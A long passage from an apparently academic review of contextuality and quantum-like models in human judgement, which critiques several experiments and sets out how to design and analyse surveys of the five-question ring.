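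The evidence of a violation also depends on which participants the researchers excluded. Of the 409 people recruited for the second experiment, they excluded 134 for inadequate answers to questions about their decision or the evidence. They argue that a valid test needs participants who have processed the information in the same way. But they excluded 38% of two groups and 22% of the group asked about the first day, so after the exclusions the groups may have differed in more than the question they answered. With everyone included, the researchers found no evidence of a violation. Waddup and colleagues conclude that they have a good but not unambiguous indication of a violation.

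Even a clear violation would have an ordinary explanation if participants judged how far their belief had moved instead of comparing two verdicts. Someone whose confidence in Smith's guilt rose from 10% to 35% and then to 60% might see no real change on either day but a clear change over the whole trial. The second experiment's instructions were meant to prevent this, but participants may not have followed them.

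The researchers also timed the answers to see whether people were silently reaching two verdicts and comparing them, which should take more than twice as long as reaching one. In the first experiment, judging change took 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.0 and 6.2 seconds for single verdicts in later trials. In the second, it took 9.0 seconds, compared with 6.5 and 5.0. Practice may explain why the single verdicts were faster, since a pilot experiment that removed the effect of practice found no difference in timing. These results suggest that people were not simply making two judgements, but Waddup and colleagues accept that participants may still have reached a verdict each time they read new evidence.

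*Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality* (Zhan, Khrennikov and Zhu, 2024) found far more violations, but its method does not remove the shifts. Participants looked at 176 drawings of a vessel that varied only in width and decided whether each was a cup. In the first experiment, three groups of 31 people saw the drawings from narrow to wide, from wide to narrow or in random order. In the second, three groups of 30 imagined the vessel holding coffee, rice or flowers.

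The researchers chose three drawings at a time and combined the correlations between them. In the first experiment, 36% of more than five million combinations exceeded the classical limit when each correlation came from a different group. None did when all three correlations came from the same group, and none could have, because each person in a group had judged all three drawings, so the group's answers already formed a joint distribution.

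The order of presentation strongly affected whether people called the same drawing a cup. This effect alone rules out the classical limit's assumption that the groups' answers come from one set of context-independent values. Zhan and colleagues conclude only this from the violations. The violations are therefore not evidence of contextuality in the CbD sense, and the experiment shares this limitation with the original analysis of the animal choices.

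### Investors' choices

Khrennikova (2025), in *Measuring contextuality in investment preferences*, returned to the design with fixed correlations but used more realistic decisions. The 837 participants lived in the United States, and 81% said they owned stocks or other financial assets. In one experiment they chose stock funds from two foreign countries, and in the other, shares in two large American companies. Each participant saw one of four contexts in each experiment. Three required one high-risk and one low-risk investment, and the fourth required two of similar risk.

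Khrennikova expected more contextuality in the unfamiliar foreign markets, where people were less likely to have settled preferences. For the country funds, D was 1.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.49. For the American shares, it was −0.22, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.07. The results agree with her prediction, although the sign of D for the shares is uncertain because the interval includes zero.

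Because the rules again fix the correlations, D is 2 − Δ. The shifts therefore totalled only 0.59 for the country funds but 2.22 for the shares. People were more familiar with the shares and had firmer opinions about them. This probably led to larger shifts because the rules sometimes forced people to choose against their preferences. Someone who strongly favours one high-risk and one low-risk company can choose both when the context requires different levels of risk, but has to give up one when the risks must be similar. Someone with no preference can pick either permitted combination in every context without shifting the totals.

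The answers to Khrennikova's follow-up questions support this reading. In the two contexts she analysed in detail, about 26% of participants agreed that their choice of countries had been completely random. Familiarity and expected returns consistently predicted which shares people chose, but not which country funds. The experiment does distinguish firm preferences from weak ones, but a positive D for the country funds does not require quantum-like preferences, because we would expect the same result from people who follow the rules and otherwise choose almost at random.

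### Real and AI-generated faces

In *Are Human Judgments of Real and Fake Faces Quantum-like Contextual?*, Bruza, Lee and Hoyte (2025) asked 200 people to say which of two faces was AI-generated. They made 20 sets of two real and two generated faces, and arranged each set in a ring so that every neighbouring pair had one real and one generated face. Each participant judged one pair from every set, which gave 50 judgements per pair. Overall accuracy was close to chance. They report that nine of the 20 sets were contextual.

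The reported result rests on a calculation error, and this design cannot show contextuality. Participants always called exactly one of the two faces fake, so all four average products are −1. Bruza and colleagues give s as 3, but s is the largest total the four products can reach when an odd number of them have their signs flipped, which here is 2. The criterion therefore gives D = 2 − 2 − Δ = −Δ, which can never be positive. Δ reflects how much the share of people calling each face fake shifted between pairs. Bruza and colleagues measured these shifts as differences in probability, which makes Δ half as large as it should be. The nine sets are those in which the shifts were relatively small.

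Fixed opinions can produce such data. Someone who thinks that the first and third faces in a ring are fake, and that the second and fourth are real, can judge every pair without changing her mind. If half the participants hold this view and half hold the opposite one, each face is judged real half the time and neighbouring judgements always differ. With fixed opinions, neighbouring judgements could not all differ in a ring of three or five faces.

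Bruza and colleagues also use an inequality from the nineteenth-century logician George Boole to argue that no joint distribution exists in this balanced case. The inequality includes all six pairs of the four faces. They set the probability of calling both faces fake to zero for every pair, but the experiment ensures this only for the four pairs that participants saw together. In the example with two fixed opinions, half the participants would call the first and third faces fake, and the other half would call the second and fourth fake. The probability of calling both faces fake is then one half for each of these two pairs, and the inequality holds.

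Bruza and colleagues distinguish contextuality from ordinary context-sensitivity. If a face looks fake more often beside one neighbour than beside another, they attribute the difference to the neighbour's features, such as its symmetry or hairline. If the data are contextual, they think the judgement was indefinite beforehand and had no causal basis. In the published peer-review record, they cite a 2023 paper by Bruza and others for a fuller argument that noncontextual judgements probably reflect values people already had. According to Khrennikova, that earlier work tested judgements of facial traits in rings of three.

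One reviewer objected that any contextuality lay in the structure of the test and not necessarily in the participants, and warned that "marginals that look alike need not have similar causes". Bruza and colleagues replied that researchers in quantum cognition usually attribute shifts in frequency to causes, and so treat a small enough shift as a sign that there is no cause. But a small shift does not rule out a cause, because opposing influences can cancel out, as they did when curry moved between menus in the canteen.

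## Designing and fielding the survey

A survey of the five-question ring can produce a total above 2 even if everyone in the population has fixed opinions. Selective dropout, careless clicking or an answer whose meaning changes between questions would be enough to cause this. These problems may not be detectable in the finished data, so researchers have to guard against them when they design the survey.

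### Wording and pretesting

A shared answer should have the same wording in both its questions, and respondents should judge it by itself. The survey software should shuffle the answers for each respondent to cancel any habit of picking the first option. The shuffle has to include the unshared answer, because people who skim the list may miss a "neither" that always comes last, and S rises whenever they do.

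Pretesting can begin with about a dozen interviews in which people answer aloud and explain what they took each answer to mean. It is a warning sign if someone, like the canteen's customers, picks an answer mainly because she prefers it to the other options.

The next step is to ask a separate sample two neighbouring questions in succession. To detect an S of 2.05, an average of at most 2% of people can be inconsistent, meaning that they would give a shared answer to just one of the two questions that share it. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 150 people, spread evenly over the five pairs of neighbouring questions. If all 150 answer consistently, that is good evidence that the rate is below 2%, because at a true rate of 2% this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.048). Few opinion questions are likely to pass this test. Kim suggests a behavioural test with five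 yes-no judgements defined in advance, and likewise warns that its measurement assumptions would need separate validation.

A pilot can then show whether the answers vary enough. Before putting 18 pairs of questions to a small language model, Kang decided to count a pair as saturated if more than half of its measured probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated, and Kang treats results from such pairs as barely interpretable.

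In the ring, S cannot exceed 2 by much if almost everyone, or almost no one, gives one of the shared answers. If hardly anyone gives answer 5, the other four answers form two neighbouring pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The frequencies in each pair total at most 1, so S can exceed 2 by no more than the frequency of answer 5. If almost everyone gives answer 5, hardly anyone can give its neighbours, 1 and 4, and S can exceed 2 by no more than the share of people who do not give answer 5. An S of 2.05 therefore requires every shared answer to have a frequency between 5% and 95%, and an S of √5 requires a frequency between 24% and 76%.

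Researchers should settle the wording using the interviews and the consistency check. They should not use the pilot to find wording that raises S, because making the unshared answers less attractive would raise S in almost any population. Once the wording is settled, they should recruit new respondents for the main survey.

### One question per person or several

Svozil's design asks each person one question, and the Snow Queen experiment gave each person one context. Cervantes and Dzhafarov argue that having respondents face every context would create a joint distribution for answers that CbD treats as having none. In the ring of five, data from such respondents would show directly who gives a shared answer to one of its two questions but not the other. S could exceed 2 only because of these people, so the researcher could simply count them.

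The drawback of asking each person only one question is that S describes the population, not any individual in it. If a shared answer has a frequency of 40%, it could mean that 40% of people would always give that answer or that everyone would give it 40% of the time, and the pooled data would look the same in either case.

Repeated measurements can separate these possibilities. In the experiment with dots in circles, Cervantes and Dzhafarov chose the number of trials per context because earlier work had found that most confidence intervals for proportions are reliable above 300 observations. They also discarded two training sessions per observer. If a similar task formed a ring of five, the calculation below implies that one observer would need about 2,400 trials to detect an S of 2.05, or about seven half-hour sessions like those in the dot experiment. But the calculation assumes that trials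 are independent, and practice or fatigue could make them dependent.

The method also needs stimuli that people cannot recognise, because they tend to remember their earlier answers. Asking each person only one question is therefore better for studying opinions, even though it cannot produce results about individuals.

A respondent can still take part in several rings. In *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, each person was randomly assigned one context in each of six rings, which produced about 37,000 pairs of choices. Choices in one ring may influence choices in the next, but random assignment spreads that influence evenly over the contexts, apart from chance differences. The six results are not independent replications, because they come from the same people.

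### What pooling can and cannot create

Pooling the answers of different people does not by itself push S above 2. No fixed type has more than two shared answers, so no mixture of types can average more than two, however much its members differ in age, party or temperament. *Contextuality-by-Default description of Bell tests* (2021) states more generally that a joint distribution can describe the population if people's opinions at a given moment do not depend on whether anyone asks about them.

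However, pooling can hide an effect. If half the population had an S of √5 and the other half were spread evenly over the eleven fixed types, the pooled S would be only 1.80.

Different people answer each question, so the argument about averages holds only if each type of respondent makes up the same share of all five groups. Random assignment achieves this apart from sampling error, which the significance test allows for. The groups can differ in size. The software should assign each respondent a question just before it appears, and all five questions should run at the same time, since opinions change and weekday respondents may differ from weekend ones. Letting respondents choose their topic would invalidate the test, because people would tend to avoid questions on which they had no clear view.

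Dropout can cause the same problem even when assignment is random. In a population that just reaches the classical limit, with equal numbers of types 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, 20% of people would give the unshared answer to each question. If half of them find the question awkward and close the page, while everyone else finishes, the unshared answer makes up 10 of every 90 completed replies, or 11.1%, and S is (5 − 0.556)/2 = 2.22. The correction for shifts would not reveal the problem, because each shared answer has the same frequency in both its questions.

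A worst-case calculation shows how much dropout a survey can stand. Count everyone who leaves after seeing the question as giving no shared answer. The total over everyone assigned is then at most 2 for fixed types. If a share m leaves each question, this total is (1 − m) times the S of those who finish, so their S can be as high as

2/(1 − m).

In the Snow Queen experiment, 1,989 people signed up and 1,799 finished, a loss of 9.6%. If a survey of the ring lost that many people after they had seen their question, fixed types could produce an S of up to 2.21. For an S of 2.05 to be more than fixed types could produce, the loss would have to be below 2.4%. People who leave before seeing their question don't cause this problem, so consent forms, background questions and attention checks should come before it.

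Tests with two question orders depend on the same condition. Kang proves that if the groups' shares differ between the orders, a mixture of groups can violate the QQ equality even when every group satisfies it. For example, suppose that, in either order, 10% of one group and 40% of another give different answers to the two questions. If the first group makes up 60% of the people asked in one order and 40% of those asked in the other, the overall disagreement rates will be 22% and 28%.

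### How many people to ask

The sample does not have to represent the whole country, because the limit of 2 applies to any group of people with fixed opinions, including students or regular panel members. However, a violation found among students or panel members might not generalise. Researchers who weight the answers should give people with the same background characteristics the same weight in every question, and allow for the resulting loss of precision.

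The sample size follows from the fact that S depends only on the unshared answers. Suppose n people answer each question and a share u of them give its unshared answer. The variance of each observed share is u(1 − u)/n. S is 2.5 minus half the sum of five such shares, so its standard error is

√(5u(1 − u)/4n).

At the classical limit, u is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.447/√n. A one-sided 5% test therefore rejects fixed types when the observed S exceeds 2 + 1.645 × 0.447/√n, which is 2 + 0.736/√n. For 80% power, the true S must be 0.842 standard errors above that threshold.

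If the true S is 2.05, u is 0.18 and the standard error is 0.430/√n. The requirement is

0.05√n = 0.736 + 0.842 × 0.430 = 1.097,

which gives n = 482 per question, or 2,410 people in all. The survey would reject fixed types if S came out above about 2.034.

If the true S is √5, u is 0.106 and the standard error is 0.344/√n. Setting 0.236√n = 1.025 gives n = 19 people per group, or 95 in all. Exact binomial probabilities support this sample size, although the normal approximation is doubtful for groups this small. Out of 95 people, 19 should give an unshared answer at the classical limit and about 10 if S is √5. Rejecting fixed types when 12 or fewer people give an unshared answer wrongly rejects them 4.2% of the time at the classical limit and detects an S of √5 80% of the time.

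These figures assume that all five unshared answers are equally common. If they are not, the standard error would be slightly smaller. Planning for 19 respondents per question would be unwise, because S reaches √5 only if every respondent's state vector points exactly along the handle of the umbrella.

Researchers should base the sample size on the statistic they intend to test. Khrennikova aimed for at least 200 people per context, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. That is a standard target for comparing averages, but it did not ensure a precise estimate of D, and her interval for the American shares included zero.

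### The cost of allowing for shifts

The calculation so far averages the two frequencies of each shared answer. Contextuality-by-Default instead takes the smaller of the two, to allow for inconsistent marginals. Sampling error makes the two observed frequencies differ even if the true ones are equal, so the smaller one is too low on average.

With a true S of 2.05, each shared answer has a frequency of 0.41. At 480 people per question:

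1. The standard error of one frequency is σ = √(0.41 × 0.59/480) = 0.0224.
2. The two frequencies come from separate groups, so their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2 = 0.0317.
3. The average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π), or 0.798, times its standard deviation. Here that is 0.0253.
4. The smaller frequency lies half that distance below the average of the two, which is 0.0127 (σ/√π).
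5. Over five answers, the sum falls by 5 × 0.0127 = 0.063.

The expected sum of the smaller values is therefore about 1.99, so a survey large enough to detect an S of 2.05 would, on average, give a corrected total below 2 even if there were no real shift.

The correction also needs a wider safety margin. When researchers average both frequencies, errors partly cancel, because extra people who give one shared answer leave fewer to give the other. If the shifts are real, one of the smaller values might come from each question, and the errors would then no longer cancel. The standard error at the limit is then √(5 × 0.4 × 0.6/n), or 1.095/√n. A test must use this standard error to stay valid in that case, which raises the margin from 0.736/√n to 1.80/√n. Adding the bias of 1.39/√n and a further 0.57/√n for 80% power gives 0.05√n = 3.76, or roughly 5,600 people per question.

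| True S, with no real shifts | People per question, averages | People per question, smaller values |
|---|---|---|
| √5 (2.236) | 19 | about 250 |
| 2.10 | 117 | about 1,400 |
| 2.05 | 482 | about 5,600 |

The correction multiplies the required sample by about twelve. With about 6,200 people, as many as Basieva and colleagues recruited, a corrected test could reliably detect an S of about 2.11 but not 2.05. Researchers who expect a small excess will do better to prevent shifts through identical wording and shuffled answers, but they still need the correction because they cannot know whether prevention worked until they check the data.

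### Careless answers and broken rules

People who click at random among three answers have an S of 5/3, because they give each unshared answer a third of the time. If they make up 10% of the sample, a true S of 2.05 falls to 2.012, and detecting the remaining excess over 2 would take about 9,000 people per question instead of 482. Other careless habits raise S. For example, if 10% of people never consider "neither", like the embarrassed consumer, they would raise a population's S from 2 to 2.05.

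Attention checks can remove some of both kinds if they come before the ring question. Khrennikova put two checks at the start, and recruited only workers who had completed at least 100 online tasks with a 95% approval rate. Such checks affect all contexts equally. Excluding people because of their answers is riskier. In the Snow Queen experiment, the share of respondents who contradicted the story was about 5% in the two contexts with Gerda and the Troll, but 8% and 14% in the other two. Removing these people may have left four groups that were no longer alike. A survey should at least report the results both with and without them, as Cervantes and Dzhafarov did.

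Some question formats let respondents break the ring's rule that neighbouring shared answers exclude each other. If a question asks for a yes or no to each of two statements, for example, respondents can say yes to both. The software could refuse such replies, as it did for Alice's meals and presents, but then the researcher would not learn how often people wanted to give them.

It is better to accept the replies and subtract them. Someone with fixed opinions who says yes to three of the five statements must say yes to at least one neighbouring pair. Four yeses include three such pairs, and five include all five. The number of yeses minus the number of double yeses is therefore never more than 2. If E is the sum of the shares of double yeses in the five questions, the limit becomes

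S − E ≤ 2.

If just 1% of respondents said yes to both statements in each question, E would be 0.05, as large as the excess the larger survey is designed to detect.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Most of the experiments on contextuality report bootstrap intervals. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the actual replies in each context, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the statistic. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. Khrennikova used 10,000 resamples. A 99.99% interval needs far more, because it depends on the most extreme 0.005% of results at each end. The Snow Queen experiment used 400,000 resamples, so 20 results lay beyond the interval at each end.

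Bootstrapping does not remove the bias of the smaller values. It adds a second round of sampling error, which lowers the sum in a typical resample by about another 0.026 at 480 people per question. D has the same problem because it subtracts the absolute size of each shift. For example, Khrennikova's interval for the country funds extends four times as far below her estimate as above it. Such an interval errs on the safer side by making contextuality harder to claim, but it also makes contextuality easier to miss.

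Basieva and colleagues added a cruder check that needs no resampling. They calculated the largest standard deviation that D could have, given the sample size, and applied Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. In the directions experiment, their weakest positive result, D was more than five of these standard deviations above zero, which gave a p-value below 0.038. Under a normal distribution, the p-value would have been below one in a million.

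A researcher who tests ten rings at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if all ten are at the classical limit and independent. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the overall risk below 5%, but raises the sample needed for an S of 2.05 from 482 to about 920 per question. Subgroups and alternative ways of sorting replies into answers also count as further tests.

The CbD criterion also involves an implicit choice of sign pattern. A ring of five has 16 possible patterns with an odd number of minus signs, and the standard formula uses whichever gives the largest total. Shavit proposes choosing one pattern before collecting any data and accepting its result. For the ring of five, this should be the pattern with five minus signs, which corresponds to the pentagon sum.

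A preregistration, which is a dated public plan, commits researchers to these choices. It should specify the wording, the shared answers, the sample size, the exclusions and when recruitment will stop. Checking the total every day and stopping once it exceeds the threshold would produce far more than 5% false positives. The plan should also define an unclear result. In Kang's plan, the QQ equality held if the whole range of possible values lay within 0.02 of zero and failed if the whole range lay outside that band. Any other result was indeterminate. Survey researchers could treat S the same way, using a confidence interval and a band around 2.

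### Control conditions

A survey should include a control ring in which a classical result is certain, such as the evening classes. Five invented students each take two full classes, and each has a different free evening. Every respondent reads one student's timetable, drawn at random, and reports what that student does on one random evening. The true S is exactly 2. If the S measured in the control is clearly higher, then dropout, carelessness or the software is producing the excess, and the opinion ring's result cannot be trusted either.

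Comparing the opinion ring with this control instead of with the number 2 would cancel errors that affect both equally. But the control total has its own sampling error, so detecting an S of 2.05 would then take about 980 people per question in each condition. The control also can't reproduce every fault of the opinion questions, because people may abandon a question about immigration for reasons that don't apply to a timetable.

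A second control should produce a violation. Respondents could toss a coin and report one of the evening's two classes, which would give an S of 2.5 and show that the analysis can detect an excess. Simulated data can also test the analysis before fieldwork begins. Kang ran the analysis software on artificial respondents whose QQ results followed from known formulas, and checked that it recovered those results.

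### Checklist

1. Word each shared answer identically in both its questions, and shuffle all the answers.
2. Interview a few people about their answers, then test neighbouring questions in succession on a separate sample.
3. Drop rings in which any shared answer is nearly unanimous, but do not revise the wording to raise S.
4. Put consent, background questions and attention checks before the random assignment.
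5. Give each person one question from the ring, and run all five at the same time.
6. Set the sample size for the corrected total as well as for S.
7. Record everyone who leaves after seeing the question, and raise the limit to 2/(1 − m).
8. Accept replies that break the rules, count them and report results with and without them.
9. Include one control with a known total of 2 and another with a known violation.
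10. Preregister the statistic, the exclusions, the number of tests, the stopping rule and the meaning of an unclear result.

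## Judging what a violation would show

Suppose a survey meets every point on the checklist and still finds a pentagon sum of 2.1, too high for sampling error to explain. At least one premise behind the limit of 2 must then be false, but the total does not show which. There are four premises:

1. **Fixed types.** Each respondent has a complete set of answers before the survey begins.
2. **No effect of the question.** Respondents report the answers they already have.
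3. **Same event.** A shared answer picks out the same types in both its questions.
4. **Same population.** Each type makes up the same share of the people who answer each question.

The first three premises imply that nobody would give more than two of the five shared answers. The fourth lets the researcher add frequencies from five separate groups as though they came from one group. A partition model assumes all four, so a total above 2 refutes it. But someone who believes in fixed types can keep the first premise and give up any of the others. The canteen's customers, for example, had fixed rankings, and S reached 2.5 only because choosing curry was a different event on each menu.

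### When some trials do not count

An optical experiment shows how much depends on the fourth premise. In *Experimental test of contextuality in quantum and classical systems*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) sent light through a device with three detectors, setting the device up for each of the five contexts in turn. Two detectors corresponded to the context's shared answers and the third to its unshared answer. Single photons gave a result equivalent to an S of about 2.23.

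The researchers then used weak laser pulses, which count as classical light and can set off several detectors or none. They found no violation when they counted every pulse, but when they counted only the pulses that set off exactly one detector, the violation was about as large as with single photons. For pulses that average 0.1 photons, their formulas imply that exactly one detector clicks about 9% of the time. S is 0.22 across all pulses and 2.24 among the selected 9%.

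The single-photon result also depends on an assumption about undetected photons. The equipment registered only about 16% of the photons, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the others would have behaved in the same way. Without that assumption, they would have needed to register more than 89.65%. The formula for survey dropout, 2/(1 − m), gives almost the same threshold, since an S of 2.23 exceeds the bound only if less than about 10% of trials are lost. Physicists can defend the assumption because they have no reason to think that the equipment loses some kinds of photon more than others, but survey researchers cannot safely assume the same about people who drop out.

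### A classical object that exceeds the limit

The second premise can fail without any quantum effects. *Violating the KCBS inequality with a toy mechanism* (Tezzin, 2022) describes a simple device that violates the pentagon inequality, also known as KCBS.

The device contains a flat object with ten sides in five colours. Opposite sides have the same colour, one in a dark shade and one in a light shade, and dark and light alternate around the edge. Measuring a colour means finding whether it comes up dark or light. The device can measure two neighbouring colours together, and each such pair has its own axis and detector. To measure a pair, the device gives the object an uncontrolled kick that spins it around the pair's axis like a tossed coin. When it stops, the detector reads the two neighbouring sides in front of it.

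Neighbouring sides always differ in shade, so exactly one of the two colours comes up dark, and each is equally likely to. If the shared answers are "this colour comes up dark", neighbouring answers exclude each other and each has a frequency of one half in both its contexts. S is therefore 2.5, above even the vector model's limit of √5.

Tezzin separates three claims in the usual classical picture: the system is always in a definite state, a measurement reveals a property that this state already fixes, and probabilities reflect incomplete knowledge of the state. The device satisfies the first and third claims but not the second. Before the toss, there is no fact about which shade will come up, so the detector has no existing shade to reveal, just as a coin in someone's pocket is neither heads nor tails. In a survey, this corresponds to people who form an answer only when asked, through an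 entirely classical process.

The result also depends on where the detectors are. Each colour belongs to two pairs, and its detectors in those pairs face opposite sides of the object, so for the same resting position one would read dark red and the other light red. Tezzin considers moving the detectors so that each colour is read in the same place in both its pairs. Four of the five pairs then still show one dark and one light side, but the two colours in the last pair always have the same shade. Fixed shades can explain this if the five colours are dark, light, dark, light, dark half the time and the reverse the other half. S is still 2.5, but the first and last colours, which are neighbours in the ring, are both dark half the time. Subtracting these double yeses brings the total down to 2.

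Measuring two neighbouring colours one after the other would expose the original device. Each measurement involves a new toss, so both colours can come up dark, which never happens when the device measures them together. The survey equivalent is the consistency check, in which the same people answer two neighbouring questions.

### Two decisions about separate things

In the strictest physical tests, the measuring devices are so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. This rules out an ordinary influence of one measurement on the other. Tull and Ozawa propose the closest equivalent they can find for a single mind. Their argument needs data that meet four conditions:

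1. Each response consists of two decisions about separate aspects of something, so that it is natural to model them as parallel processes.
2. The marginals are consistent.
3. The CHSH sum, C, is above 2.
4. C is no higher than 2√2, the limit for vector models.

In a parallel model, the respondent's mental state has two parts. The A questions act only on the first part and the B questions only on the second, though the two parts may be correlated from the start. A parallel model can fit only if the marginals are consistent. If they are, a CHSH violation excludes every classical parallel model, but the fourth condition still allows a quantum one.

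Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that a quantum parallel model is available, although Tull and Ozawa write that it does. Suppose that every question gets a yes half the time, and that the two answers always match in three contexts and match 60% of the time in the fourth. C is then 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, which is just below 2√2. But in a vector model, two questions whose answers always match have the same effect on the state vector. If this holds for A₁ and B₁, for B₁ and A₂, and for A₁ and B₂, it must also hold for A₂ and B₂, so their answers would match every time instead of 60% of the time. A researcher therefore has to check all four correlations as well as C.

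The argument depends most on the first condition. Tull and Ozawa prove that if a respondent can take the decisions one after the other, a classical model can reproduce any joint data with consistent marginals. She can even produce the frequencies that reach 2√2 with a coin and a memory. She tosses the coin to answer whichever question she considers first, then gives the same answer to the other with probability 85.4%, or 14.6% if the pair is A₂ and B₂. Every question gets a yes half the time, and the order makes no difference. She only needs to know what the first question was when she answers the second, which is not possible in a parallel model.

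They also show that classical parallel models can fit exactly the same joint data as sequential models in which answering changes nothing. A CHSH violation thus excludes a kind of model that an order effect already excludes. The new test's advantage is that it would make the usual alternative explanation, that one answer disturbed the other, harder to believe. If the order within each pair made no difference and no marginal shifted, the data would show no visible sign of a disturbance.

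Tull and Ozawa suggest showing people a video and asking one question about the sound and one about the image. The sound question is either whether it was loud or whether it was far away, and the image question is either whether it was red or whether it was natural. For consistent marginals, the share of people who call the sound loud must be the same whichever image question accompanies it. Ideally, separate data would show no order effect between a sound question and an image question. The two sound questions should affect each other, however, because a vector model can exceed 2 only if they are incompatible. A second version uses two images and asks of each either whether it is red or whether it is natural. Tull and Ozawa offer both versions as rough ideas for psychologists to improve.

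They expect the requirement of consistent marginals to be the main obstacle, because different parts of the mind are connected. A person who is wondering whether a landscape looks natural may listen to its soundtrack differently. All the earlier data sets they examine fail this requirement. In one, Diederik Aerts and colleagues asked people to choose two compass directions as the best example of "two different wind directions". The results give C = 2.48. But 38% of people preferred north-east to south-west when the other choice was between north and south, compared with 55% when it was between east and west. The shifts in all four choices add up to Δ = 0.68, so D is −0.20 and the data are noncontextual under Contextuality-by-Default.

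Aerts and his colleagues prefer to treat the pair of choices as a single, indivisible measurement, so the marginals need not be consistent. Tull and Ozawa object that no known theorem rules out a classical model of the same form, since such a model could simply store the observed frequencies for each pair. They suggest looking for violations in areas where psychologists already use separate variables for different aspects of perception.

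### Fewer parameters and better predictions

Vector models could be worth using even if nobody rules out their classical rivals. As Tull and Ozawa acknowledge, the classical models that their theorems guarantee contain all the observed probabilities as parameters, so their fit explains nothing. If a projection model accounted for a large data set with very few parameters, that would be strong evidence for it. The best example so far of this kind of success is the QQ equality, which has no parameters to fit.

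The ring of five could provide another example, even if S stayed below 2. Suppose every respondent has the same state vector, with real coordinates, and the five shared answers lie along the ribs of the umbrella. Two angles then determine the vector's direction and therefore all five frequencies. If the vector tilts 20° from the handle towards the first rib, the frequencies around the ring are 78%, 18%, 50%, 50% and 18%, which makes S 2.14. A researcher could estimate the two angles and still have three independent predictions to test. Fixed types offer no such predictions, because the shares of the eleven types can vary freely. But this advantage disappears if respondents' states differ, because a mixture of states has enough freedom to remove all three predictions, leaving only limits such as √5.

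The best-known quantitative comparison concerns a gambling experiment by Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer. In it, 100 people had to play a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, and could then choose whether to play it again. Before the first gamble, they said whether they would play again if they won and whether they would if they lost. Once they knew the result, they made a final decision, which often differed from the plan. Standard expected utility theory does not allow such changes if people's preferences are stable.

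Barkan and Busemeyer based their explanation on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They proposed that people ignore the imagined first result when they plan but include the real one when they decide. Suppose each gamble either wins $200 or loses $100. The planner compares these outcomes with zero. After winning $200, she chooses between keeping it and gambling again for a total of $400 or $100. Both totals are gains overall, so the second gamble may look more attractive than it did in the plan. In the quantum-like model, the two possible results of the first gamble interfere with each other until the planner learns which one occurred.

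Busemeyer, Zheng Wang and Richard Shiffrin compared the two models in 2015 with Bayesian methods, which favour a model that fits well but penalise one that could have fitted almost anything. Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) report in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* that the data favoured the quantum-like model. They then added a third model, in which people compare the options one feature at a time and stop at the first clear advantage, and again found strong evidence for the quantum-like model over both alternatives.

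Such a comparison can only rank the models that researchers include, and critics have proposed other classical ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, players cooperated more often when they did not know the opponent's move than when they knew it. The conventional classical model cannot explain this because it assumes that each uninformed player expects either defection or cooperation. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) instead gives each player a degree of expectation between 0 and 1. Players who think cooperation is 50% likely then form a separate group, and may cooperate more than players who are certain either way. This model treats the ambiguity that a quantum-like model puts inside each person as a difference between people. Its drawback is that it needs some rule for how cooperation depends on expectation.

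Predicting new data is a harder test of a model than fitting old data. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) describes an experiment in which people watched evidence accumulate and rated their confidence twice. The researchers fitted a classical and a quantum-like model to the results for some time intervals, then used the fitted models to predict the results for others. They concluded that an accurate account needed features of both models.

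Costello, Watts and Fisher ran four experiments to compare a quantum-like model of probability judgements with a classical one, in which people follow ordinary probability theory but make random errors. The models make different predictions about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people made about Linda. If one event causes another, the quantum-like model predicts that people will rate the combination as more likely than the effect alone, but not as more likely than the cause alone. The classical model predicts both mistakes, and participants made them equally often. Certain sums of judgements also deviated from probability theory in the way the classical model predicted. Christopher Fisher co-wrote both this paper and the gambling comparison, and the two papers reached opposite conclusions using different tasks.

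Quantum-like modellers have since adopted random error too. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, add a sampling process that turns a person's subjective probabilities into stated judgements. This makes comparisons fairer, because both sides can now allow for noise, but it also makes the quantum-like model more flexible. So far, quantum-like models predict better than particular rivals on some tasks, but no comparison has established a general advantage.

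### Two readings of a genuine violation

If the shared answers are the same events and the five groups are alike, a total above 2 means that either the first or the second premise is false. Respondents may have had no answers until someone asked, which Svozil describes as properties that emerge from the act of measurement. Or they may have had fixed answers beforehand, and the questions changed them in ways that cancelled out in the totals.

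Navoni and colleagues prove that the second reading is always available for a ring of five. Any results with consistent marginals could come from a population in which everyone has the same fixed answers, if each question alters those answers at random in the right proportions. They illustrate this with a photon experiment in which S was 2.24, and calculate the smallest alteration, by their measure, that could explain its results.

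In survey terms, their solution starts with fixed types whose S is exactly 2. Someone who would have given one shared answer switches to the question's other shared answer 24% of the time. Someone who would have given the unshared answer switches to each of the two shared answers 24% of the time and keeps the unshared answer the other 52%. The rule is the same for all five questions, so the marginals stay consistent.

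If ε stands for this 24%, the effect on S is easy to calculate. The shares of people who have each shared answer add up to 2, and the shares who do not have it add up to 3. The first group still gives the answer with probability 1 − ε, and the second now gives it with probability ε. The new total is

2(1 − ε) + 3ε = 2 + ε.

An error rate of only 5% would therefore be enough to produce an S of 2.05. One plausible source of such errors is the embarrassed consumer's habit of avoiding the unshared answer.

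The consistency check could help distinguish this explanation from a vector model, which predicts no inconsistent answers. If the errors on the two questions are independent, an error rate of 24% means 36% of people would give the shared answer to only one of them. Even with an error rate of 5%, nearly 10% would, unless they remembered their first answer and repeated it.

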